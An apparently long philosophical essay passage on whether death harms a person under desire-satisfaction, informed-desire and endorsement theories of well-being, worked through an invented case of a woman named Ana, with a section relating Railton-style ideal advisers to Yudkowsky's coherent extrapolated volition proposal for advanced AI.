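| Bright clothes at 75 | Thwarted if she wears grey | Lapses |
| To finish her book | Thwarted if she abandons it | Thwarted |
| A moonrise swim next summer | Lapses | Lapses |
| Private letters | Fulfilled if nobody ever publishes them | Fulfilled if nobody ever publishes them |

The wishes about clothes and swimming look alike in D but differ in C. Death makes the wish about clothes lapse because Ana never reaches 75, and the wish about swimming lapse because she no longer has it. Since the dead presumably want nothing, any desire that depends on its own persistence also depends on the person being alive. But a desire can depend on the person being alive without depending on its own persistence, as the wish about clothes does.

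Death differs from a change of mind. Plenty of people would gladly drop a project that had come to bore them but would hate to die halfway through it. If Ana feels this way about her book, she wants to finish it unless she changes her mind. That desire lapses in C, where she changes her mind, but her death thwarts it in D, where she never does.

### Thwarted desires and lost years

Williams thought that we have good reason to object to a death that thwarts our categorical desires. *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views* (2015) contrasts categorical desire views, on which death is bad to the extent that it thwarts such desires, with the deprivation account. On a categorical desire view, how bad D is for Ana depends on how far it thwarts her desires about the book and her other projects, while on the deprivation account it depends on the 150 she would have gained in L.

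The deprivation account and the view that counts only thwarted desires differ on how bad death is for someone with few projects and good years ahead. A newborn baby has no categorical desires, so the thwarted-desire view implies that dying isn't bad for the baby, which is hard to accept. The deprivation account avoids this implication because it also counts the good that would have come from desires the baby would have acquired later.

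A similar problem affects C. Williams held that a future is worth wanting only if it offers some hope of satisfying the desires one has now. If C offers no hope of satisfying any desire that now makes Ana want to live, it is hard to see why she should prefer it to D, yet in the grid she does, by −2 to −6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she might prefer it because it seems reasonable to think now that it would be good to develop and fulfil desires one doesn't yet have.

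Someone worried about death might try to have fewer desires that it could thwart, which the encyclopedia calls "thanatizing" one's desires. Ana could replace her desire to finish her book with a desire to finish it if she lives, which death could not thwart. Steven Luper objects that death also harms people by stopping them from having desires and fulfilling them. Even if Ana rewrote all her desires this way, she would still lose the 150. To avoid that loss too, she would have to give up every desire worth fulfilling, which would be as bad for her as the harm she was trying to avoid.

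### Whether later events can harm the dead

Suppose Ana dies tonight and her executor publishes the letters in ten years. Aristotle reported a popular belief that the dead can still suffer misfortune, and Nagel thought breaking a deathbed promise injures the person who died. The usual objection is that an event can't affect someone who is already dead. Ernest Partridge, who thought we can wrong the dead but not harm them, wrote that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life".

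George Pitcher answers that the victim is the living Ana. Tonight she wants the letters to stay private for good. If the executor is going to publish them, it is already true tonight that she will not get what she wants. On Pitcher's view, she is harmed at the times when she has the desire, and the later publication matters because it makes it true at those times that the desire will not be fulfilled. Joel Feinberg and Luper also defend posthumous harm by appealing to desires. None of their views requires the executor to cause anything in the past. Similarly, if a runner sets a record today that someone will break next year, it is already true today that her record won't last, even though next year's race has no effect on today's.

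This deals with the worry about causation, but such a truth may not be a harm. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes cutting his cheek while shaving. It then becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to him. A sceptic will say the same about Ana and her letters. David Velleman comes close to this when he argues that we think of a person's current well-being as a fact about the present, not a relation to her future. But he allows that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and so the value of a life.

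Parfit imagines wanting a sick stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never meets him again or learns of it. It is implausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers a *Success Theory*, which counts only a person's desires about her own life. Suppose he is an exile who can't communicate with his children. On this theory, it is not bad for him if an avalanche kills one of them, but it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of his mistakes as a parent, since he wanted to be a successful parent and has failed.

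Parfit then supposes that the children's lives go badly only after he has died. He argues that if his ignorance made no difference while he was in exile, his death can't make a difference either, because it only ensures that he will never know. On this theory Ana's letters probably count, since keeping her friends' confidences is part of how she wants to live, but a hope that a distant stranger recovers would not count.

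Another argument for posthumous harm rests on Feinberg's definition of death as the first moment at which a person doesn't exist. On this definition, death can harm her only if things that happen after she has ceased to exist can harm her, so anyone who rejects posthumous harm must also deny that death harms her. But the sceptic can reject the definition. The process of dying takes place while she still exists, and it can deprive her of the years she would have had.

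Parfit's comparison with the exile leaves out that death not only ensures he will never know, but also ends his desire. Partridge thinks this is decisive, because an event can harm someone by thwarting a desire only if she still has the desire when the event happens. Parfit answers that some of our desires are not conditional on our continuing to have them. He wants to have been a successful parent even after he is dead, just as Ana wants the letters to stay private.

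That shows how much ground the desire covers. It doesn't show that fulfilling it after her death would be good for her.

### When a fulfilled desire does someone good

Partridge's objection relies on the rule that getting what one wants is good for a person only if she still wants it when it comes. Heathwood's example of a skydiver who dreads the jump by the time his birthday comes seems to support this rule, but it would equally support a weaker one, that desires count unless the person gives them up. Unlike the skydiver, Ana hasn't changed her mind, so the weaker rule would still count her desire about the letters.

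The simple desire theory that Heathwood defends in his 2011 paper doesn't require a desire and its fulfilment to overlap in time. In one of his examples, a father's sons go to college after he has died, and Heathwood counts this among the satisfactions in the father's life. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood is also inclined to count desires that a person has now about other times.

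The choice of rule affects Ana's lifetime total. Suppose keeping the letters private would count as +5 for her and publishing them as −5, and her total is otherwise 200 if she dies tonight. On Pitcher's view, her total is 205 or 195, depending on what the executor does. On that view one of these figures is already correct tonight, though nobody can yet tell which. On the overlap rule, her total is 200 either way, because she no longer wants anything by the time anything happens to the letters.

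The overlap rule excludes posthumous harm but not the harm of death, so it does not lead back to Epicurus. It does imply that her death does little harm by thwarting her desires, because the book remains unfinished only at times when she no longer wants to finish it. The one exception might be a wish, in her last moments, not to die, and she need not have even that wish if she dies painlessly in her sleep. But she still loses the 150 that L would have added, because she would have kept wanting things and getting them while she wanted them. Heathwood makes the same point about Lois, who visits a dinosaur exhibit. Being eaten by a dinosaur would be bad for her mostly because she would miss an enormous number of future satisfactions.

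### Dying for someone else's sake

A theory that counts people's wishes for others as part of their own good may seem to make self-sacrifice impossible. Mark Overvold described a man who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he takes his own life and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and have happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, though with spells of guilt about not sending his sons to the college, and that he knew all this when he chose.

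Heathwood uses *Life Preferentism* for the view that one life is better for a person than another if he prefers it. The father prefers the short life, so it is best for him and he sacrifices nothing. Asking what he would want if he knew more makes no difference, because he already knows the facts. By the same reasoning, no informed, voluntary choice is a sacrifice. Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt, took this to show that some desires don't bear on a person's own good.

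Overvold proposed counting only desires that involve oneself. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much. If someone's strongest desire tonight is for her team to win, and it does, something has gone well for her even though she wasn't playing.

Heathwood's own reply keeps all the desires and changes how they count. For each life, we add up how often and how strongly the father gets what he wants, minus the times he doesn't, rather than asking which life he prefers. Suppose the college is worth 40 to him if the sons go and −40 if they don't, and that his last moments contain frustrations worth −2. The rest of his long life would have been worth 5 a year for thirty years. From the day of the choice, the short life then adds 40 − 2 = 38 and the long one adds 150 − 40 = 110. The short life, which he prefers, is worse for him by 72, so choosing it is a real sacrifice.

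Heathwood rejects the objection that nobody who vividly knew these figures would choose 38 over 110. He answers that people often know what they will want later without being moved by it now, as when they put off going to the dentist. He adds that the person need not be irrational. He imagines a good Samaritan who must choose between a decadent life while everyone else is miserable and a life of toil while everyone else flourishes. She chooses toil, even though an evil genius will adjust her desires so that the decadent life contains far more satisfaction.

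In Ana's grid, Life Preferentism uses today's row. Heathwood's method treats her ranking of whole lives as just one desire among many and adds up what happens in each column. He also prefers this method because people's attitudes to the same life change over time, so a theory based on those attitudes would imply that a life can be good overall relative to Monday and bad overall relative to Friday. He thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long a life was relative to Monday.

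Parfit uses an imagined drug to illustrate a problem with adding up satisfied desires. After someone injects you with it, you wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose. You always have one available, and neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful. If we add up satisfied desires, the addiction has made your life much better, which is hard to believe. Parfit's solution is to count only *global* preferences, those about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. Most people would globally prefer not to be addicts.

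But global preferences raise the problem of self-sacrifice again. Heathwood imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto himself. Because this person prefers the life that ends there to the longer one, a global theory implies that dying was best for him.

Heathwood hopes to avoid both problems by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the first, wanting something just means being disposed to try to get it. In the second, it means finding the thing appealing, and he thinks only desires of this kind bear on how well a life goes. His example is a person who craves the last slice of pizza all evening but lets a friend have it. She does what she most wants in the first sense, since she chooses it and would choose it again. But the slice is what appeals to her, so giving it away is a small loss for her. Counting future desires couldn't have explained this loss, because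 she goes on living and never regrets the choice.

This distinction doesn't help much with Overvold's father, who presumably finds the thought of his sons at college very appealing. It doesn't need to in the original case, where the thirty years outweigh the college. But suppose he has only one year left, worth 5 apart from the college. If the college still counts for 40 or −40, the short life adds 38 and the longer one adds −35, so dying early is better for him by 73. Heathwood could accept this. He says that a donor who would be racked with guilt if he gave nothing makes no literal sacrifice by giving, though he may still deserve praise. But a man who gives up his last year for his sons seems to have lost something. The overlap rule allows for this loss, because the college comes too late to add anything to the short life, which is then worth −2. If his disappointment about the college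 would have taken 3 from the remaining year, living on would have been worth 2, so he gives up 4 by dying. But anyone who adopts the rule for this reason must also accept that publishing Ana's letters does her no harm.

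## What a fully informed self would want

Some desires rest on mistakes. Someone may want to drink from a glass because she thinks it contains water, when it contains bleach. Informed-desire accounts set such desires aside. They also seem to give the right answer about the adolescent who wants to shoot himself after missing a night out, because he would presumably want something else if he saw the rest of his life clearly.

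### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick considered a theory of this kind in the *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He noticed that some kinds of conduct spoil people's desires, so that a man may live until his death as "a contented pig" when he could have been something better. His later desires are then a poor guide to his good. To avoid this, Sidgwick considered defining a man's future good as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and pictured them adequately. In Ana's grid, this means using today's row after improving Ana's information.

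Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea into the twentieth century. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection on the facts, including what carrying out each plan would be like. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) also appeals to fully informed desires. John Harsanyi asked in 1982 what a person would prefer if she had all the relevant information, reasoned with the greatest possible care and was in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

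An informed person can have different needs from an uninformed one. Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. We can learn little about what would be good for the labourer from that self's desire for hard mathematical problems.

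Peter Railton's version, from 1986, avoids this by turning the informed self into an adviser. On his formula, a person's good consists in what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances". He must also make no cognitive errors and have no lapses of instrumental rationality, which is skill at choosing means to one's ends. If we call the actual person A and the informed one A+, then:

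*X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's situation, would want A to want X.*

In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help, so he would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead, even if he were not thirsty himself.

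### An adviser whom death does not remove

Because A+ is hypothetical, she can fill a complete row of Ana's grid. Suppose that vivid knowledge of the life of prayer softens Ana's view of C, and that knowing how well L would go makes her mind death more:

| Standpoint | L | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana today | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| Ana today, fully informed | 9 | 2 | −7 |
| Ana later, in D | | | |

If a vase would have shattered had someone dropped it in May, that remains true even if a fire destroys the vase in June. Likewise, it will still be true after Ana's death that she would have rated D at −7 tonight if she had been fully informed.

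The adviser has to start from someone, though. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the philosopher David Sobel (2009) describes the procedure as taking the actual person as she is and then improving her information. After tonight there is no actual Ana in D, so the bottom row stays empty however much information we imagine adding. On this account, we get an answer about D by going back to an Ana who is still alive. We then have to explain why we should consult tonight's Ana about L and C as well, where later Anas are available. A person who never exists offers no starting point at any time, which is one reason to consult a guardian angel about her instead, meaning an adviser who is someone else.

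To prefer L to D, A+ also needs some desires for Ana that are not conditional on Ana's being alive.

### What there is to know about being dead

According to Sobel, information matters because it gives a person a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but love it once she tries it, so her present indifference does not show that she would get nothing from it. John Stuart Mill relies on the same idea in his test of "competent judges", which holds that if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that one is better for her.

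Nobody can be acquainted with D in this way. The three lives are the same until tonight, so L and C include every experience Ana has in D. After tonight, D contains no experiences for A+ to sample.

In *Death: The Ultimate Transformative Experience*, Evan Thompson (2017) builds on a footnote by the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls a person's own death the ultimate transformative experience and says the person is "particularly ill-equipped to approach it rationally". A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without it and changes what they want. Thompson means the whole process of dying, not the state of being dead. He quotes Ken Chung, a philosopher who died of pancreatic cancer at 39. A month before his death, Chung wrote that his friends did not know, and probably could not know, what dying was like. He also thought that healthy young people want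 to shape the rest of their lives, whereas someone as ill as he was may care more about living and appreciating what remains. An adviser who had experienced such an illness might well give better advice about the last months of a life. But Ana dies painlessly tonight, so this knowledge would not help A+ compare D with L.

A+ does know some facts about D. She knows that the book stays unfinished, what the executor does with the letters, and how Ana's friends cope. She also knows in detail the thirty years Ana would miss. If death is bad because of what it takes away, that knowledge might seem to be all she needs.

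To test this, imagine two versions of A+, both of whom know L perfectly. One wants more years like these and strongly prefers L to D. The other is an Epicurean, who would enjoy the years if she had them but does not mind missing them. Neither has overlooked a fact or chosen poor means to her ends. On the deprivation account, Ana loses 150 by dying, whichever adviser she has. On the informed-desire account, D is far worse than L if the first is her adviser and no worse if the second is. Requiring every adviser to mind missing good years would simply build the deprivation account into the description of the adviser.

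Defenders of informed desires expect well-informed people to differ. Two people who taste the same pineapple and disagree about it are both reacting to pineapple, but A+'s attitude to D can only be a reaction to L and C, and to the thought of having neither.

Knowledge of the years a person would lose by dying helps most when she wants to die because she wrongly expects those years to be bad. In *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), Brandt argues that a decision to end one's life can be rational but that depression can distort it. He thinks other people may be justified in intervening when the decision is clearly irrational, and that they have an obligation to assist when it is rational. If the distortion is a false forecast of the person's future, accurate information about that future corrects it.

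The harder case is someone whose wish to die does not depend on a forecast. In the comments on a blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), one reader imagines a man who wants to die but would be very happy if he got over his depression, and suggests that his informed self would choose recovery. The post's author replies that if the man wants future happiness at all, suicide was never the best way to fulfil his desires. If he does not want it, his informed self will not want it either, because Railton adds only information and skill at choosing means, without changing the man's ultimate ends. Another reader thinks that a flood of new information could easily change what someone ultimately wants, and the author reports that Railton gave much the same answer in person. The author is unconvinced, arguing that if learning everything about snails happened to make people want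 to count blades of grass, this would be a quirk of human psychology and would hardly show that counting grass is good for them. Vivid knowledge of thirty happy years may likewise give the man a new desire to live, but on the author's view we would still need to know whether the information gave him a reason for that desire or merely caused it.

### Too many voices and too many lives

In 1994, well before he defended idealising, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections.

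He calls the first "too many voices". People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many possible advisers, one for each moment at which we might idealise them, and these may disagree. Ana has one adviser based on tonight's Ana and others based on the Ana who has spent ten or twenty years in prayer. A person's death doesn't add any more advisers. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires weighing them against each other, which is as hard as comparing the preferences of different people. They might all agree once they knew enough, but someone would have to argue for that.

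The second and third objections concern how one adviser could know many lives. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. After thirty years of prayer, A+ could not experience a busy social life as Ana would. The best arrangement Sobel can find is for A+ to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

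His second objection is that remembering a life in this way may be very unlike living it. When the memories return, A+ will look back on the years of prayer from an outlook shaped by every other life she has led, and she may no longer grasp what those years meant to the Ana who lived them. His third objection is that the procedure might drive A+ mad. We can't simply stipulate a sane adviser, because anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her might go mad too.

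Connie Rosati argued that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is different, because eating liquorice ice cream does not change a person's tastes. To appreciate either life fully, someone must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the argument does not affect accounts that require only as much information as the person is capable of having.

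These objections mostly affect the comparison of L with C, since A+ has no life in D to live through, forget or misremember. But mistakes about L also affect the comparison of L with D. If the recovered memories led A+ to value Ana's thirty years at 3 each when they are worth 5, she would put the loss from death at 90 instead of 150.

### Better off dead

Sobel's remaining objection is about the adviser's attitude to the person she advises. A+ reasons without error, knows everything relevant, and has experienced a level of perfection that Ana will never reach. Once used to this, A+ may find Ana's condition so limited that she would rather die than return to it. She would then want Ana to want D, which makes D good for Ana on Railton's formula.

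Sobel compares A+ to someone thinking about her own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. She may find that life intolerable compared with the one she had before, even if it still contains enough good to be worth living. Her judgment would then reflect how much worse her life has become more than how good it still is. Nagel's brain-injured man, who is as contented as an infant, makes the opposite mistake because he no longer understands what he has lost. Both are much worse off than before, but it does not follow that either would be better off dead.

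With Ana's numbers, suppose that A+ is used to a life worth 20 a year and sees anything less as a loss. Ana's years in L are worth 5 each, so they look to A+ like −15 each, or −450 over thirty years, and she prefers D. Yet the same years add 150 to Ana's lifetime welfare. More generally, let *w* be what each of Ana's coming years is worth and *b* the yearly level that the adviser is used to:

- The biased adviser favours death if *w* < *b*.
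- Death is better for Ana only if *w* < 0.

The two verdicts conflict whenever *w* is between 0 and *b*, which covers every life that is worth living but less good than the adviser's.

An adviser can also favour death without being biased. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept that death is sometimes good for a person. It would be good for Ana if the years ahead were bad enough, whatever her adviser was used to. We could therefore check a verdict by imagining advisers who are used to different levels. If the verdict changes with the adviser while Ana's life stays the same, it reflects the adviser's position.

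But this check treats the value of Ana's years as something the adviser can get wrong. Railton defines Ana's good by what the adviser wants, so he cannot easily say that the adviser is mistaken about it. David Enoch makes a similar complaint about every theory that idealises desires. We change the battery in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to change the battery.

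Sobel (2009) answers Enoch by comparing the adviser to someone in a careful test of ice creams. The testers have people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they react to what the ice cream is really like, without a trace of toothpaste spoiling the taste. The testers do this without consulting a correct answer. Likewise, we could say that an adviser fresh from a perfect life is still affected by it and has not yet reacted to Ana's life as it is for Ana. This seems a fair way to call her biased without assuming an independent fact about Ana's good. But to remove this bias, A+ would have to forget her own life for a while, which brings back the trouble with amnesia, and even then she could not experience D.

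A quirk of wording can produce the same verdict even if the adviser feels no contempt. In one of Railton's formulations, the informed adviser, A+, considers what she would want A to want if she were in A's actual condition. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* describes a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes less intelligent than he was before, an extreme version of the common wish to die rather than live with Alzheimer's disease. His A+ has the same desire. Returning to his condition would be a steep decline for her, so she would want to be dead in his place, even though he has not declined.

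The philosopher Liz Harman suggested fixing what the desire refers to before idealising him. A+ then wants him never to become less intelligent than he actually is now. The post's author prefers to ask what A+ wants on the supposition that she is, and always has been, in his condition. One reader objects that his condition includes not being A+, which makes it unclear how much of her knowledge she may use. The author answers that she can use all of it as facts about the world, as long as she does not treat it as something she would know in his place. Either approach stops A+ from wanting him dead merely because he is less intelligent than she is, and leaves his original wish unchanged. If he developed dementia, A+ could still want him to die, because he would have changed.

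### Why Ana should listen

Rosati also doubts that people have reason to care what such an adviser wants. A+ needs empathy to understand how much the actual person hurts her friends when she freely points out their faults. If the actual person has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Norlin considers it an empirical question whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes.

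Shemmer reports a related objection, that the informed person is not really oneself. Rosati is unsure how much weight it has, since an adviser might have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as she speaks to the concerns that made someone seek advice. Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations and so can't properly handle the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can count a person's ideals among her motivations. Ana's adviser would then have to consider her present ideals about work and friendship, even when assessing a life in which she gives them up.

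The authority of advice matters more when the advice is to die, because Ana cannot try it out. Zhuang explains that Railton wants the facts about a person's good to feed back into her desires. Lonnie, for example, might drink something clear by chance, feel better and gradually start to want clear drinks when he is ill. If A+, Ana's fully informed self, wrongly recommends solitude, Ana may find out within a year and go back to her friends. If A+ wrongly recommends death and Ana follows the advice, she can neither discover the mistake nor reverse it.

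Don Loeb, who largely agrees with Sobel, adds that learning enough might take lifetimes and that an adviser's judgments may keep changing with more information. We could limit the adviser to what science knew in the person's own day, but Loeb thinks this would make her good depend implausibly on when she lived. These difficulties are more troubling for a verdict in favour of D than for one in favour of L, because Ana can reconsider a verdict for L next year.

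Shemmer points out that Railton's formula does not require A+ to wish Ana well. An adviser might want a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for his actual self, and we would conclude that he had a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer. Requiring benevolence might rule out such bad advice, but it would make the formula circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at her well-being, which the formula is supposed to define.

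Shemmer proposes a weaker requirement, that A+ should give only advice she could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to someone whom that person reasonably trusts. This would exclude some of the verdicts that worry Sobel. A woman who enjoys her years does not have to accept the justification "Your years are worth less than mine", though she might have to accept "Your years will contain more pain than anything you care about". Shemmer thinks that even the best version of Railton's view clashes with ordinary intuitions about well-being.

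### A parliament of possible selves

Yudkowsky (2004) relies on much the same idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes a goal for an AI far more capable than people. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agree, instead of following a list of good things. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, illustrates the idea for one person with a friend who asks for orange juice. There is none in the refrigerator, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as far too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

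Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that a machine may have to work out at least part of what individuals would want before it can work out what humanity would want, and that Sobel's objections then apply. But they see an important difference in purpose. Railton's theory defines what is good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. The machine only needs a method for finding out what is good for people, which can be useful even if it sometimes errs.

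Their model adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. The machine simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become delegates, who vote on what should happen and trade support with one another. This procedure for reaching a decision answers the complaint about too many voices. The model also avoids the objections about memory and madness, because no delegate has to live through several lives and forget them.

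No delegate in the parliament has experienced all the possible lives, so each may misjudge how her own compares. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could lead to what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". The simulated people might also be detailed enough to matter morally, in which case switching them off afterwards could amount to killing them.

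The parliament has a further problem when one of the outcomes is Ana's death. Suppose that L is not available, and that tonight's Ana would rather die than lead the life of prayer in C. If the parliament has one delegate for tonight's Ana and one for each later decade of C, it chooses C by three votes to one, because changing Ana's values adds delegates who like the change, while her death adds none. Perhaps the later Anas should win, since they would enjoy their lives, but the number of delegates settles the matter without any argument for that.

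Muehlhauser and Williamson leave the fourth objection open. They say it plausibly still holds against the parliament, and that they wanted to show only that the strength of Sobel's objections depends on how the machine extrapolates people. Voting might not help. It can settle disagreements among the delegates, but if all of them have become so much wiser and more capable that ordinary lives look wretched to them, they will agree that Ana is better off dead. Trading may not help either. As Arbital explains, Bostrom's model lets a delegate who cares intensely about one decision use most of her influence on it.

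In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts a related criticism by Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, the delegates bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, one of them will be chosen at random as dictator. Suppose that 99 of 100 delegates would each create something worth 1 to the others, and that the last one sincerely prefers an outcome worth −100 to them. The expected value of the lottery for one of the 99 is about 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do slightly better with an outcome worth 0 to them, so the last delegate can demand almost everything in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky concludes that the bargaining should not start from such a lottery. In Ana's case, even one delegate who wants her dead strongly enough could distort the result.

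In response to the fourth objection, one commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post argued that an extrapolated self who looks down on ordinary life should recommend raising the actual person to that self's level instead of killing her. The commenter thought that a machine able to create such a self could raise the actual person too. This may be good advice where it is possible, but it doesn't settle how the adviser should rank L and D when those are Ana's only options.

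In his own comment on the post, Yudkowsky attributes the problem to how people weigh losses against gains. In experiments, a loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases, and judging outcomes by how far they fall from one's present position can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A machine would have to remove such inconsistencies anyway, by giving each outcome a value that does not depend on the judge's present position. An adviser corrected in this way would no longer see Ana's 5 a year as a fall of 15. This removes the bias Sobel describes, but Yudkowsky describes the corrected values as values of experiences the original person could have. D contains no further experiences, so someone still has to decide what value to give their absence.

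A machine's designers could also treat a recommendation to kill ordinary, contented people as evidence that they had extrapolated badly. Arbital treats other absurd results the same way. If a method finds no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being destroyed by a machine that makes paperclips, its designers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate people's wishes. Railton can't so easily reject a verdict for being absurd, because on his theory the adviser's verdict settles what is good. But Arbital also warns against trying a dozen methods until one gives acceptable answers, because that method would probably still have flaws that the designers hadn't noticed.

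## Approval on reflection

An ideal adviser is imaginary, so she can still be imagined judging Ana's life after Ana's death. Endorsement theories rely instead on what the actual person thinks of her life. As Bykvist describes them, they define a person's good as a combination of objective worth, such as moral or intellectual excellence, and the person's own endorsement. Strict versions require both, so a distinguished career does nothing for someone who sees no point in it, and wholeheartedly approving of a worthless life doesn't make it good for her. Milder versions allow that an achievement can do a person some good even if she doesn't care about it. If two lives are equally worthwhile, her preferences can break the tie. L and C may well be equally worthwhile, since work, friendship, solitude and prayer are all respectable things to live for.

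Ana could approve of a life before she leads it, while she is leading it, or when she looks back on it. These judgments can differ, as when someone dreads a job, enjoys it for years and later thinks it was a waste of time. Ana can approve at all three times in L, but only in advance in D.

This evening she can already look back with pleasure on everything she will ever experience in D, but L and C contain the same fifty years. D differs in that she gets no more years after those, and she can approve or disapprove of that only beforehand.

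### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist starts from two natural ways of linking a person's attitudes to her good:

- *World-Bound Well-Being:* a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it while leading it.
- *Dominance:* one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

Endorsement theorists would apply World-Bound Well-Being only to worthwhile lives, and Dominance only to lives that are equally worthwhile. Even then the two principles can contradict each other. Bykvist shows this with only a grid of numbers, but we can imagine a woman who could become either a critic, which would make her hard to please, or a teacher, which would make her generous.

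| Standpoint | Critic's life | Teacher's life |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a critic | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a teacher | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. As a critic she would be neutral about her life (0), so by World-Bound Well-Being the critic's life is not good for her.
2. As a teacher she would favour her life (6), so the teacher's life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so the critic's life is not better.
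4. But she would prefer the critic's life as a critic (0 against −2) and as a teacher (8 against 6), so by Dominance it is better.

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. His rule is to compare the cells on the diagonal, which record what she would think of each life while leading it. The critic's life gets 0 and the teacher's life gets 6, so the teacher's life is better for her.

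He has other reasons to distrust Dominance. Suppose that someone would rate two lives at −20 each if she led one of them, and at 20 each if she led the other. She is indifferent between them either way, so anyone who looks only at her preferences must call them equally good, although she would detest one and love the other. Dominance can also go round in a circle. Call three lives X, Y and Z, and suppose she would rank them like this:

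- If she led X: Z, then X, then Y.
- If she led Y: X, then Y, then Z.
- If she led Z: Y, then Z, then X.

Life X is better than life Y from the standpoint of both, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X.

A drawback of Bykvist's solution is that a person's preference between two lives no longer settles which is better for her, even if she would have the same preference in both. Our teacher will always wish she had been a critic, but on Bykvist's view she is better off as she is. An example in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two menus, each with a pill as a starter. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and you then get the sorbet. The other makes you hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and you then get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream whichever menu you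 choose, but you should obviously choose the sorbet menu, because you will love what you eat.

### Extending the principles to death

Bykvist's grid leaves out worlds in which the person does not exist, so the extension of his principles to D is this report's, not his. The extension counts only the attitudes Ana has after tonight, so an opinion she holds this afternoon does not count as a view from inside either D or L.

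World-Bound Well-Being counts L and C as good for her, since she would rate them at 9 and 8 while living them. Read literally, it denies that D is good, because she does not favour D after tonight. But Bykvist also holds that a life is bad for her only if she disfavours it, and neutral only if she is neutral about it. D meets neither condition, so it has no place on the scale, and we can't infer that it ranks below L.

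Dominance can't be applied either, because it requires a preference from inside both lives, and there is none from inside D. If we restrict it to the standpoints that exist, only the surviving Ana's preference counts. The table shows the results of this restricted version for L and for two other ways her next thirty years might go, again with invented numbers.

| Ana's later years | Her rating of that life | Her rating of D | Restricted Dominance |
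|---|---|---|---|
| Work and friends, as in L | 9 | −7 | Living is better |
| Constant pain | −8 | −3 | Dying tonight is better |
| Dull and disappointing | −1 | −5 | Living is better |

The verdicts on L and on the life of pain are what most people would expect, so the rule does not automatically favour survival, even though only a survivor's preferences count. The dull life is a less clear case. World-Bound Well-Being counts it as bad for Ana because she disfavours it, but she would rather have it than have died at 50.

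Restricting Dominance also removes what made it attractive. Dominance seemed compelling because a person who would prefer the same life whichever one she led would not disagree with that preference in either life.

The middle column of ratings has a deeper problem. Bykvist's main lesson, which he also draws in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), is that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to how good that life is for you. If Ana survives, she never leads D beyond tonight. So if the lesson applies to death, her ratings of −7, −3 and −5 are irrelevant to how good D is for her, but the restricted rule has to use them.

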